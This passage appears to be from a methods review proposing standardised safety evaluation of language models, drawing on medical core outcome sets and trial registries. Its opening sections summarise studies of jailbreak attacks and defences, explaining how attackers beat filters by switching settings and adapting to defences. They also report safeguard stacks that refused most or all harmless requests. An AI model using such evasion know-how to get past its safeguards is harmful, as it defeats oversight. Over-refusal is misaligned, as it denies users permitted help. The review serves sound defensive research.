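Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried a defence in which the model paraphrases each request before answering it. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise is two more successes in 20 prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall is uncertain too, because the rule-based judge missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe, and most of these came from Llama-3.1-8B. Niloy and Rahaman call the results provisional.

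Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide better evidence that a defence can work on one model and not on another. They tested a SmoothLLM-style defence, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority. On 100 attack prompts developed against an undefended Vicuna-7B, the defence cut the success rate from 76% to 54%. On 100 prompts developed against an undefended Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 15% without the defence and 17% with it.

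The defence relies on small alterations spoiling an attack, so that most copies lead to a refusal. The researchers suggest that the alterations may instead disrupt the model's refusals, in which case most copies lead to compliance and the majority vote selects a harmful answer. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others. Whatever the reason, an average over several models could hide a model on which the defence does nothing, so papers should report results for each model separately.

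### Repeated and adapted attempts

A real attacker can try again, change the attack's settings or study the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that 12 published defences failed, fully or substantially, against attackers who adapted to them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Even without adapting to a defence, an attacker can usually choose among many settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report how success varies across these settings instead of giving one figure. They ran one attack in 36 settings on the same 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 81% of requests in its best setting and 16% in the average setting, but it succeeded on every request in at least one setting. On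 Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 17% in its best setting, 3% in the average setting, and 43% in at least one setting.

Two proposed summary measures are variant sensitivity and union coverage. Variant sensitivity is the gap between the best and average rates, divided by the best rate. For Mistral-7B this is (81 − 16) / 81, or about 0.80, so the best result is far from typical. Union coverage is the share of requests that succeed in at least one setting, which is 100% here.

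These measures matter because a developer may test a filter only against the best-known setting. On Mistral-7B, the second-best setting succeeded on 80% of requests. A filter that blocked only the best setting would appear to eliminate the attack, but an attacker who switched settings would still do almost as well as before.

Maple and colleagues would still report the best rate, but they point out that other settings reach requests that the best one misses. This is their response to the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because a capable attacker would use the best setting. Many papers already break their results down by setting, but they rarely show which requests succeeded in which setting, so readers cannot work out union coverage. The researchers do not ask groups to test every combination, only to report full results from the settings they have run.

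Their measures still depend on the choice of settings. Adding ten useless settings would lower the average without making anyone safer. Union coverage also rises with the number of attempts, as any success rate over repeated attempts does. The researchers did not run the best setting 36 times, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from repetition rather than variety. Judge errors also accumulate over the 36 attempts. Readers therefore need the list of settings, the number of attempts and the judge's error rate alongside the result.

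### Several safeguards together

Developers often stack safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% still get through.

Most real pairs would fall somewhere between these cases. For filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose failures have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

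p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would let through 5.5%.

The formula applies only when both filters receive the same inputs. An attacker who faces one filter at a time can write a different prompt for each, and an attacker who faces the whole system has to get one prompt past everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three estimands:

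- **Shared vulnerability:** whether the same harmful goals are reachable past each safeguard when the attacker tailors a prompt to each one.
- **Shared failure:** whether two safeguards miss the same prompt.
- **Success against the assembled system:** how often an attacker succeeds after tailoring prompts to the whole stack.

Two filters could be vulnerable on all the same goals but to different prompts, with each filter catching the prompts that get past the other. When safeguards are combined, one may also alter the text that the next one receives, so testing them separately cannot show how the whole system will behave.

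Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three in a preregistered study. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B: two filters for unusual text, two classifiers that read the model's activations, a guard model, a safety prompt, and the SmoothLLM-style defence. They ran an automated attack with 100 harmful goals against each safeguard, in three independent runs.

Measuring shared vulnerability requires a baseline, because some goals are easier to reach than others whatever the defence. Two runs of the attack against the undefended model succeeded on similar goals, with an average correlation of 0.62 across three estimates. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, which is smaller than the largest difference between the three baseline estimates (0.094).

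The safeguards failed on many of the same goals, but the researchers could not attribute this to similarity between the safeguards, so the study's main result is negative. Adjusting for how easy each goal was to achieve against the undefended model removed 71% of the association.

Failures can also be correlated because the safeguards barely work. In the test of shared failure, two safeguards blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, and two others blocked only 7 and 30. The failures of these four were almost perfectly correlated because the safeguards had almost no effect. The researchers could see this only because they had also sent the same prompts to the undefended model.

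The next table gives the results for the assembled systems. The predictions combine tests of each safeguard on its own. They count an attack as successful if its goal got past every safeguard in those tests, and a harmless request as refused if at least one safeguard led to a refusal.

| Outcome on Vicuna-7B | Six safeguards, without the guard model | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with the strongest safeguard alone | 65% | 3% |
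| Attack success, predicted | 47% | 2% |
| Attack success, measured | 57% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused, predicted | 56% | 60% |
| Harmless requests refused, measured | 82% | 83% |

Without any safeguard, attacks succeeded 74% of the time and the model refused 8% of the harmless requests. If the six safeguards failed independently, multiplying the attack success rates for each one alone would give about 14% for all six together, a quarter of the measured rate. Adding the other five safeguards to the strongest one lowered attack success by only seven percentage points. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

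Over-refusal was also worse than the individual tests predicted. The seven-safeguard system refused 23 of the 100 harmless requests, even though no safeguard caused them to be refused on its own. When applied to Llama-2-7B, the same seven safeguards stopped all 300 attacks, which would look perfect in a paper that reported only attack success, but they also refused all 500 harmless requests in two test sets.

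Both models are small and date from 2023, and the attacks used a single message, so the percentages may not carry over to current commercial systems. But the gaps between the predicted and measured results are good evidence that researchers should test a stack as a whole before making claims about it.

### A fixed test and a changing attacker

Robustness is an awkward outcome for a core outcome set because the result depends on how strong the tester's attacks are. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, the guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. They then used a different automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts and succeeded 22% of the time without the guard model and 19% with it. Readers could judge the guard model excellent or not worth installing, depending on which result they saw.

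A robustness score also goes out of date. Attackers find new methods, and developers can train their safeguards on the prompts in a published test. Scores on a fixed test may therefore improve each year while real protection stays the same or gets worse.

Researchers can fix the testing budget and the date, and report both. For example, a paper might report that in December 2026 a named attack succeeded against a filter on 8% of requests within 50 attempts. That result remains an accurate record after better attacks appear, and another group can repeat the test with a different filter.

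*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots attack success against the computation used so far and reports how much it takes to reach 50% success. With ten attempts, a low-compute attack succeeded on 99% of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% of requests to one with 7 billion. Although these rates are similar, reaching 50% success took nearly three times as much computation on the larger model (22.8 trillion operations per request, compared with 8.2 trillion on the smaller one).

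Part of this difference is because a larger model needs more computation for every answer. A slow guardrail could look robust for the same reason if researchers counted its computation as part of the attacker's. Reporting the number of attempts as well would help. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes measuring the predicted number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. Researchers can estimate this from a few attempts, which saves money, but the estimate relies on a fitted statistical model that the paper checked on only one set of harmful requests.

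A tester's budget is informative only alongside the name and version of the attack, because testers with equal budgets can differ in strength. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Two attacks took more computation to reach 50% success against the safety-trained version than against the ordinary one. A third reached 50% against the safety-trained version but failed to do so against the ordinary one within ten attempts.

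A core set could name a small, dated group of attacks, set a budget for each, and replace the group on a published schedule. To compare an old filter with a new one, researchers would have to rerun the old one against the current attacks, so its developers would need to release the code or keep the filter available. Tests by attackers who adapt to each defence are harder to standardise, because the tester must design a new attack each time and two teams with the same budget may differ in skill. Researchers can still report the date, the hours and attempts spent, and what the testers knew about the defence. The resulting success rate is a minimum, since a more skilled attacker might do better.

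## How medicine builds core outcome sets, and how often trials use them

A core outcome set for language-model safety would need agreement on its contents and researchers willing to use it. Medical researchers have worked on both problems for more than thirty years. They now have a fairly standard procedure for reaching agreement and have published hundreds of sets, but they have had much less success in getting trialists to measure every outcome in a set.

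### The rheumatoid arthritis set

The best-known core outcome set is for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames and gradually damages the joints. Williamson and colleagues recount in *The COMET Handbook* that it began when two researchers noticed that European and North American trials measured different outcomes, which made the results very hard to combine. Their group, OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), held its first conference in Maastricht in 1992. In 1994 the World Health Organization and an international rheumatology league approved a core set of seven outcomes for drug trials: tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, the patient's overall assessment, the physician's overall assessment, and acute phase reactants (signs of inflammation in the blood). Trials that last a year or more should also include X-rays to check the joints for damage.

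Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, describe the problems the set was meant to solve. Earlier trials rarely included patients' own assessments of their health. Some measures hardly changed when patients got better, and others duplicated each other.

OMERACT later developed sets for other rheumatic diseases, and groups working on pain and eczema started similar projects. Since 2010, the COMET Initiative has promoted core sets in every area of medicine. *A survey of knowledge, perceptions and use of core outcome sets* (Bellucci, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had published 370 studies describing 447 sets by the end of 2019.

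### How developers agree on a set

*Developing core outcome sets for clinical trials* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2012) sets out the usual steps. Developers first define the scope, meaning the condition, patients and treatments the set covers. For example, a set might cover every treatment for severe obesity or only surgery.

Developers then compile a long list of candidate outcomes from earlier trials, reviews and interviews with patients. Because trials can miss rare harms, they may also search observational studies. Participants can usually propose additions, and one maternity-care project accepted any outcome that at least two people suggested.

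Many developers shorten the list with the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds. Patients, clinicians and researchers rate each outcome from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means limited importance, 4 to 6 means important but not critical, and 7 to 9 means critical. Between rounds, the organisers show participants how the group rated each outcome and let them change their ratings. Participants rate remotely and usually anonymously, so a senior clinician is less able to sway the others than in a meeting.

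The developers also need a rule for deciding when the group has agreed. Williamson and colleagues give this example:

- An outcome goes into the set if at least 70% of participants rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3.
- It stays out if at least 70% rate it 1 to 3 and fewer than 15% rate it 7 to 9.
- Any other result counts as a lack of agreement.

Suppose 100 people rate fatigue and 72 call it critical. If 10 of the others give it a low rating, fatigue goes into the core set. If 18 do, the group has not reached agreement, because too many people think fatigue hardly matters. Williamson and colleagues accept that such thresholds are somewhat subjective. They advise developers to write the rule into the study's protocol, because anyone who chose it after seeing the votes could pick a rule that gave the result they wanted.

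The make-up of the panel can matter as much as the rule. Suppose every patient rates fatigue as critical but only 60% of clinicians do. On a panel of 20 patients and 80 clinicians, 68% call it critical, which is just too few to meet the rule. On a panel of 50 patients and 50 clinicians, 80% do. Some developers therefore count each group's votes separately, but then they must decide what to do when the groups disagree. Shorey, Williamson and Dodd (2025) describe one such disagreement in *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake*. For a set covering hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, patients voted to include "symptoms" and health professionals did not. The steering committee gave priority to the patients and recommended that trials measure symptoms where appropriate.

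A final meeting usually follows the survey, and participants there discuss the outcomes that remain in doubt. If they still disagree, the developers can recommend a smaller set that everyone accepts.

Most developers choose measurement instruments only after this. They look for evidence that an instrument measures what it should, gives consistent results and is practical to use. They use a checklist called COSMIN to judge the studies behind each instrument. Sometimes no instrument is good enough. Trials of breast reconstruction, for instance, had measured 906 different outcomes, fewer than 20% of which were defined or measured with a validated tool.

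The rheumatoid arthritis set is older than this procedure. Its developers relied on conferences and expert meetings, and OMERACT did not involve patients until 2002. Once patients took part, fatigue emerged as a major outcome that the set lacked. OMERACT recommended measuring it, but by 2013 neither the American nor the European professional body had approved an updated set. In Kirkham and colleagues' sample, only four of the 19 trials published since 2007 reported fatigue.

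### Use in rheumatoid arthritis trials

Kirkham and colleagues examined 350 rheumatoid arthritis trials to see whether the core outcome set had changed what investigators measured. The table compares trials published up to 1994 with later ones. Disease-modifying drugs slow the disease itself, and biologics are a class of drugs introduced after the set.

| Treatment and length of trial | Measured the full set, up to 1994 | Measured the full set, after 1994 |
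|---|---|---|
| Disease-modifying drugs, under a year | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Disease-modifying drugs, a year or more | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Symptom-relieving drugs, under a year | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Biologics, under a year | No trials | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Rehabilitation, under a year | 0 of 47 | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The longer trials measured the full set less often, partly because their set also included joint damage, which requires paying for X-rays and for experts to read them. Seven of the longer drug trials measured everything in the set except joint damage.

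The increase came from investigators converging on the same outcomes, not from trials measuring more of them. The average trial had reported six or seven clinical outcomes since 1990. Kirkham and colleagues also wrote to the investigators of the later drug trials. Of the 25 who had measured the full set and replied, 24 had known about it when they designed the trial, and 21 of those said it had directly influenced their choice of outcomes. Only half of the investigators contacted replied, but their answers are better evidence that the core set caused the increase than the rising trend alone.

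Use continued to grow. The COMET Initiative's *COS Uptake* reports that 60% to 70% of trials used the full set in 2009 and more than 80% of drug trials did by 2016, a level that held until at least 2018. A well-supported set therefore took about fifteen years to be used in full in two thirds of trials.

### Use of other sets

Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for all research on uptake, the share of studies that measure the outcomes a core set recommends. Researchers had checked only 17 of 337 sets. Eleven sets had figures for full use, which ranged from 0% of trials for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Rheumatoid arthritis was an exception. For eight of the eleven sets, at least one study put full use at 20% or less.

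These figures depend on which trials the researchers included. The 82% comes from a study of 50 trials, all of which had a patient-reported outcome, although two larger studies also found just over 80%. For an osteoarthritis set, one study found that 45% of trials used the full set, and another found that 14% did.

Full use is also a strict standard. If trials measured each outcome with 90% probability, independently of the others, the share that measured all n outcomes would be 0.9^n, which is 48% for seven outcomes and 15% for eighteen. Full use can therefore be low even when trials measure most of the core outcomes. But coverage of individual outcomes was often poor. Of the trials of opioids for chronic pain, 99% measured pain and only 7% measured how patients got on with other people, although both were core outcomes.

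Hughes and colleagues saw no relationship between a set's length and its use, although this arithmetic suggests that short sets should do better. A set for spinal cord injury with only one outcome reached 3% uptake. That figure understates the set's use, because the study covered trials as far back as 1946 and the set dates from 2007. The set for bronchiectasis, a chronic lung disease, provides a fairer test. It has 18 outcomes, five of which its developers named as priorities. Shorey and colleagues checked the planned outcomes in the registry entries of 24 trials registered after the set was complete. No entry included all 18 outcomes, and only one included all five priorities. Shortening a set evidently does little to increase its use if investigators don't know about it or don't want it.

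In the same study, uptake was much higher for the six-outcome set for hidradenitis suppurativa, with 12 of 19 trials planning to measure all six outcomes. But the average number of matching outcomes had started to rise in 2016, two years before the set appeared, so the set may not be the main reason for the increase.

Other recent studies found little or no change after a set's publication:

- **Macular degeneration:** *Assessing uptake of the macular degeneration core outcome set in clinical trials* (2025) covers 159 trials of treatments for this eye disease and compares the trend in coverage before and after the set appeared in 2016. Average coverage rose by 0.24% a month before publication and 0.07% a month afterwards, and neither trend was statistically significant.
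- **Coronary artery disease:** Beerman, Dean and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the uptake of the core outcome set in randomized controlled trials*, analysed 433 trials. Before the set appeared in 2015, the average trial included 11.5% of its 23 outcomes, or between two and three. Later trials included slightly more. The researchers call the increase not significant but give a p-value of 0.012, which would pass the usual 5% test. Either way, the increase was small.
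- **Oesophageal cancer surgery:** *A Systematic Mapping Review of Core Outcome Reporting in Surgical Research* covers 58 studies, 22 of them published after the set. None reported every core outcome, and the average was four.

Trials in leading medical journals also rarely report using core outcome sets. *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials* (Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues, 2022) examined 95 trials published in five of these journals over six months. None reported using a full set, and 93 did not report using one at all.

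That result sounds worse than it is. For 62 of the 93 trials, the researchers found no relevant set that had existed when the trial began. They compared the outcomes of the other 31 trials with each relevant set, making 39 comparisons. In nine of these, the trial had measured every core outcome at least approximately, without mentioning the set. Investigators may have chosen the same outcomes independently, or used the set without saying so. Barnes, Kirkham and colleagues (2017), in *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment*, had already concluded that citations are a poor guide to whether trials use a core set. To find out whether a trial followed one, a reader has to check which outcomes it measured.

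### Why investigators leave core outcomes out

Many investigators have not heard of the relevant set. Thirteen told Kirkham and colleagues that their drug trials had not measured the full rheumatoid arthritis set, and nine of them had been unaware of it. Finding a set can also be difficult. Half of the 30 non-users who answered Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues said they had searched for a set before their trial, but only four had looked in COMET's database, which exists to help people find them.

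Six of those who searched found a set but still did not use it, for reasons such as a different patient population or a regulator's preference for other endpoints. When asked what discourages use in general, respondents most often cited investigators' preference for choosing their own outcomes (68%), followed by poor knowledge of the sets (61%), the limited scope of existing sets (42%) and the burden on patients (36%).

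Partial use is common too. Among 21 investigators in Bellucci and colleagues' survey who had worked on a trial with a core set, only nine said the trial had measured every outcome in the set. Both surveys probably overestimate use, since people with an interest in core sets are more likely to answer. Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues received responses from a third of the trials they contacted, and Bellucci and colleagues received them from 3% of 1,913 investigators.

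Interviews better explain why people resist using core outcome sets. Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022), in *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*, interviewed 13 lead investigators of British trials for which a relevant set existed. Seven had used the set in full, three in part and three not at all. Several worried that long lists of outcomes would exhaust patients with repetitive questionnaires, but were less concerned when staff could take the data from medical records. Some spoke of "territory", meaning that researchers who have developed their own scale may resent a set that leaves it out. One said that clinicians in their specialty felt outsiders had written the set. Another asked who has the authority to declare a set obsolete.

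*Core outcome sets in cancer clinical trials* (Lawlor, MacLennan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reasons from cancer researchers. Those who had decided against using an available set mentioned the number of outcomes and a lack of time and infrastructure.

Some of these obstacles would be smaller for language models, because testing them does not require patients to fill out long questionnaires. Computing costs and researchers' attachment to their own benchmarks might be obstacles instead.

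### What may set rheumatoid arthritis apart

The most common explanation for the success of the rheumatoid arthritis set is that regulators endorsed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 1998, and full use began to rise soon afterwards. Companies seeking drug approval have good reason to measure the outcomes regulators expect. Hughes and colleagues note in their review that industry-funded trials were more likely to measure the set, and that more than 80% of the trials in one assessment had commercial funding. Rehabilitation trials, which rarely lead to an application for drug approval, hardly used the set.

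The timing does not prove that the regulators caused the increase. The professional bodies behind the set also informed the regulators' guidance, so the same campaign may have influenced both regulators and investigators. Rehabilitation researchers had another reason to ignore the set. One told Kirkham and colleagues that its outcomes were not very relevant to rehabilitation. The evidence from other diseases is mixed. Use of the osteoarthritis set fell over time, and the study that found this noted that regulators' recommendations were inconsistent. In Beerman and colleagues' study of coronary trials, the type of sponsor made no significant difference.

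The American College of Rheumatology's improvement criteria also made full use of the set much more likely. They combine all seven outcomes into a single judgment of whether a patient has responded to treatment, so investigators who use the criteria have to collect all seven. Kirkham and colleagues did not test how much of the increase this explains. They counted every component of such a composite as measured, even if the trial had not reported it separately.

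In most fields, regulators could not play the same role without new guidance. Saldanha, Dodd and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance*, looked for EMA or FDA guidance on the conditions covered by 98 recent sets that patients had helped to develop, and found it for only 38. The EMA's guidance typically included 70% of the core outcomes and the FDA's 52%, or 46% and 26% when counting only exact matches. A company could therefore follow the FDA's guidance and still omit nearly half of a core set. None of the 38 sets referred to the guidance, which suggests that their developers had paid little attention to what companies already had to measure.

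Funders and journals encourage the use of core outcome sets more gently. A large British funder asks applicants to include established core outcomes unless they have a good reason not to. According to Hughes and colleagues' review, 38% of applicants to one of its funding streams between 2012 and 2015 searched for a set, though searching doesn't guarantee use. In interviews, some of the British lead investigators also mentioned encouragement from funders or journals to use a set. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* now recommends that trialists explain their choice of outcomes in their reports and state whether these belong to a core set. This recommendation is easy to follow, and readers can quickly see whether a report has followed it.

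### Harms, overlapping sets and missing instruments

Some core sets don't cover harms adequately. The rheumatoid arthritis set has no item for side effects, so a drug trial could measure every outcome in the set and report nothing about safety. Two investigators who knew of the set told Kirkham and colleagues that they had not measured all of it because their trials were mainly about safety. Harm outcomes also most need protection from selective reporting. Bellucci and colleagues cite a review of 102 trials which found that 65% of harm outcomes were incompletely reported, compared with 50% of benefit outcomes.

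Side effects differ between treatments, so a core outcome set for every treatment of a disease cannot list each drug's particular risks, and investigators are free to add them. Developers can reasonably leave out specific harms for these reasons, but not harm altogether, since a set can include a general item, as the bronchiectasis set does with serious adverse effects.

Listing a harm does not ensure that trials will measure it, however. Acute kidney failure is in the coronary set, but only 2.1% of the trials included it, the lowest figure for any of the 23 outcomes. Macular degeneration trials usually measured sharpness of vision but seldom the drawbacks of treatment. Investigators appear to be most willing to adopt core outcomes they would have measured anyway.

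Sets can also overlap, which weakens the case for having a standard. Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues found that 9 of the 31 trials with a relevant set had more than one. Two investigators could each follow a core set for the same disease and still measure different outcomes. COMET's database is meant to prevent duplication by showing developers which sets already exist, but it can't prevent anyone from starting another. Some overlap is reasonable, because a set for all patients with a cancer and a set for those with advanced disease serve different purposes, but investigators then need clear advice on which one applies.

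Even within a single set, outcomes can be hard to tell apart. The bronchiectasis set includes both "shortness of breath" and "adverse effect: shortness of breath". Shorey and colleagues could not tell from the registry entries which one a trial meant, so they treated them as the same outcome.

The lack of agreed instruments is probably the most serious of these criticisms, because it affects even investigators who measure every outcome in the set. One of the British lead investigators raised this problem with quality of life, which each trial could measure differently. When Kirkham and colleagues counted use of the rheumatoid arthritis set, they accepted a broad range of instruments and found that trials still varied in which ones they used. Their figures therefore show agreement on what to measure, but not how far investigators agree on how to measure it.

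Supporters answer that instruments are selected later in the process and that this work is under way. OMERACT has a procedure for it, and an international group is selecting instruments for hidradenitis suppurativa. But if the instruments are selected years after the core outcome set, the set gives investigators little practical help until then. Investigators may also lose trust in it. Missing or disputed instruments were among the reasons for low use in four of the 26 studies that Hughes and colleagues reviewed.

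### What counts of use cannot show

Core sets are supposed to make results easier to combine and to reduce selective reporting. Both aims require trials to measure the outcomes in the set. The studies above mostly count how many trials do so, which doesn't show that the sets achieve either aim.

The rheumatoid arthritis trials provide the best indirect evidence on combining results. Two trials can be compared on a full set only if both measured it. If trial teams decide independently and a share u of trials measure the full set, both trials will have measured it in u² of pairs. That is 4% of pairs at 20% use and 67% at 82% use. The increase in use since 1994 should have made many more comparisons possible, although differences in instruments will have reduced the benefit.

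Reviewers usually combine results one outcome at a time, so the rates for single outcomes matter more to them. They could already combine pain scores from the opioid trials, since nearly every trial measured pain. A core set adds most for outcomes that trials would otherwise omit, and those outcomes often have the lowest uptake. *Effects of Interprofessional Collaborative Practice in Older Adults' Hip Fractures Care*, a review that combined trials of team-based care, found that the trials used a five-outcome set for hip fracture inconsistently, partly because 46% of them were older than the set.

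Systematic reviewers would also have to look for the core outcomes, because a review's readers don't benefit from trials measuring an outcome if the review doesn't look for it. Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues cite an analysis of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in them, in which only 7% reported using a core set to inform their choice of outcomes.

There is even less evidence on selective reporting. A core set should make omissions easier to spot, but trials can still measure an outcome without publishing it. One of Kirkham and colleagues' respondents had measured the full set but forgot to report one outcome. A trial can also count as using the full set when it publishes only a composite result, so readers can't tell whether pain improved or disability got worse.

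A direct test of whether core sets reduce selective reporting would compare the outcomes that trials planned with those they published. If core sets do reduce it, core outcomes should go unreported less often than other planned outcomes, especially when the results are unfavourable, and the difference should grow after a set appears. Shorey and colleagues suggest checking the publications from their trials against the registry entries, which would be a first step. None of the uptake studies described here made the full comparison.

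Most of the people who study uptake also promote core sets. Paula Williamson, who chairs the COMET Initiative's management group, is an author of many of these studies, and Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues disclose that all of them had previously expressed a preference for using core sets. These researchers have mostly found low use, so there is little reason to suspect them of exaggerating it. Their claims about the benefits of core sets deserve more caution because they still rest largely on reasoning about what would happen if investigators used the sets.

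## What trial registries changed and what they did not

Medicine's most direct remedy for selective reporting is the trial registry, a public database in which investigators list a trial's outcomes before enrolment begins. Most published trials now have an entry, so researchers can compare the planned outcomes with the reported ones. The primary outcomes differ in about a third of trials, and investigators seldom mention the change.

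### How registration works

To register a trial, investigators fill in a standard form. The minimum content set by the World Health Organization (WHO) includes the disease, the treatment, who may take part, the number of participants, and the primary and main secondary outcomes. Anyone can read the entry. Investigators can change it later, but registries that meet the WHO's criteria must keep a history of the changes. Readers can therefore compare the outcomes registered before the trial began with those in the published paper. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of such comparisons, gives an example. The investigators had registered sharpness of vision at six months, but the primary outcome in their paper was how many participants became short-sighted within three years.

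Readers who compare a trial's paper with only the latest version of its registry entry can miss earlier changes to its outcomes. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* found 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry entries of 122 trials, but only nine between the last entries and the papers. Investigators may have had good reasons for many of these changes, but late changes are harder to defend. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found 51 trials with substantive changes to their outcomes. In 31 of these, investigators registered the change after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and in another 19 they registered it after publication.

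Laws and journals both pushed investigators to register trials. A 1997 US law required registration of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that, from 2005, its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling anyone. Thousands of other journals now say they follow this policy. The Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical research, also requires registration before enrollment. The United States and the European Union require registration of most drug and device trials by law. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reports that registration rose dramatically as a result.

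### Fewer successes in large heart trials

If registration stops investigators from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, fewer trials should report success. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

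Earlier investigators had more freedom to measure many outcomes and then present a successful one as primary. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If they had been free to present those outcomes as primary, between 12 and 14 of the later trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. Switching could therefore have produced the earlier results, but these figures don't show that it did.

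The dates also complicate the explanation. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so their investigators cannot have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov before starting. Only one of the 18 found a benefit. Registering partway through a trial may still have discouraged investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than the rules now require.

Over the same period, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes, and new reporting guidelines appeared. Outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. About half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, used a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery as the primary outcome. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks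 and similar events. This shift explains little of the decline, because success also became rarer among the trials that counted such events, falling from about half to one in 21.

Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that tougher comparisons caused the decline, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. They acknowledge that their study cannot show that registration caused it. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no such effect in 169 acupuncture trials, where 53% of the registered trials and 56% of the unregistered ones had a significant primary result. That comparison isn't decisive either, because investigators who register their trials may differ in other ways from those who don't.

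### Checking 67 trials by hand

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested more directly whether investigators keep to their plans. They examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

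For each trial, the researchers looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and used the registry entry if they found none. At least three of them checked each trial, and the initial assessment took between one and seven hours. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared a change to it, so their misreporting figures cover only undeclared changes.

Across 67 trials, trial authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. In 13 trials, they left out at least one primary outcome. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. The researchers who checked the trials found discrepancies in 58 of them and sent the journal a correction letter about each one. The journals published 23 of these letters.

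| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 2 of 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 78 of 111 (70%) | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 141 of 218 (65%) | 16 of 20 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 190 of 404 (47%) | 0 of 20 |

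The Annals and the BMJ published too few trials in the period for a fair comparison with the others. The New England Journal had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters. The Lancet published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Only one of the 58 trials, in the BMJ, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

### What editors and trialists said in reply

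Some editors did not accept the researchers' standard. Those at the New England Journal said they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and did not have space to report every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues answered that authors routinely found space for outcomes they had not planned. Trial reports in that journal contained an average of 2.9 undeclared additional outcomes. The editors also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this can take up to seven hours, and few readers will spend that long.

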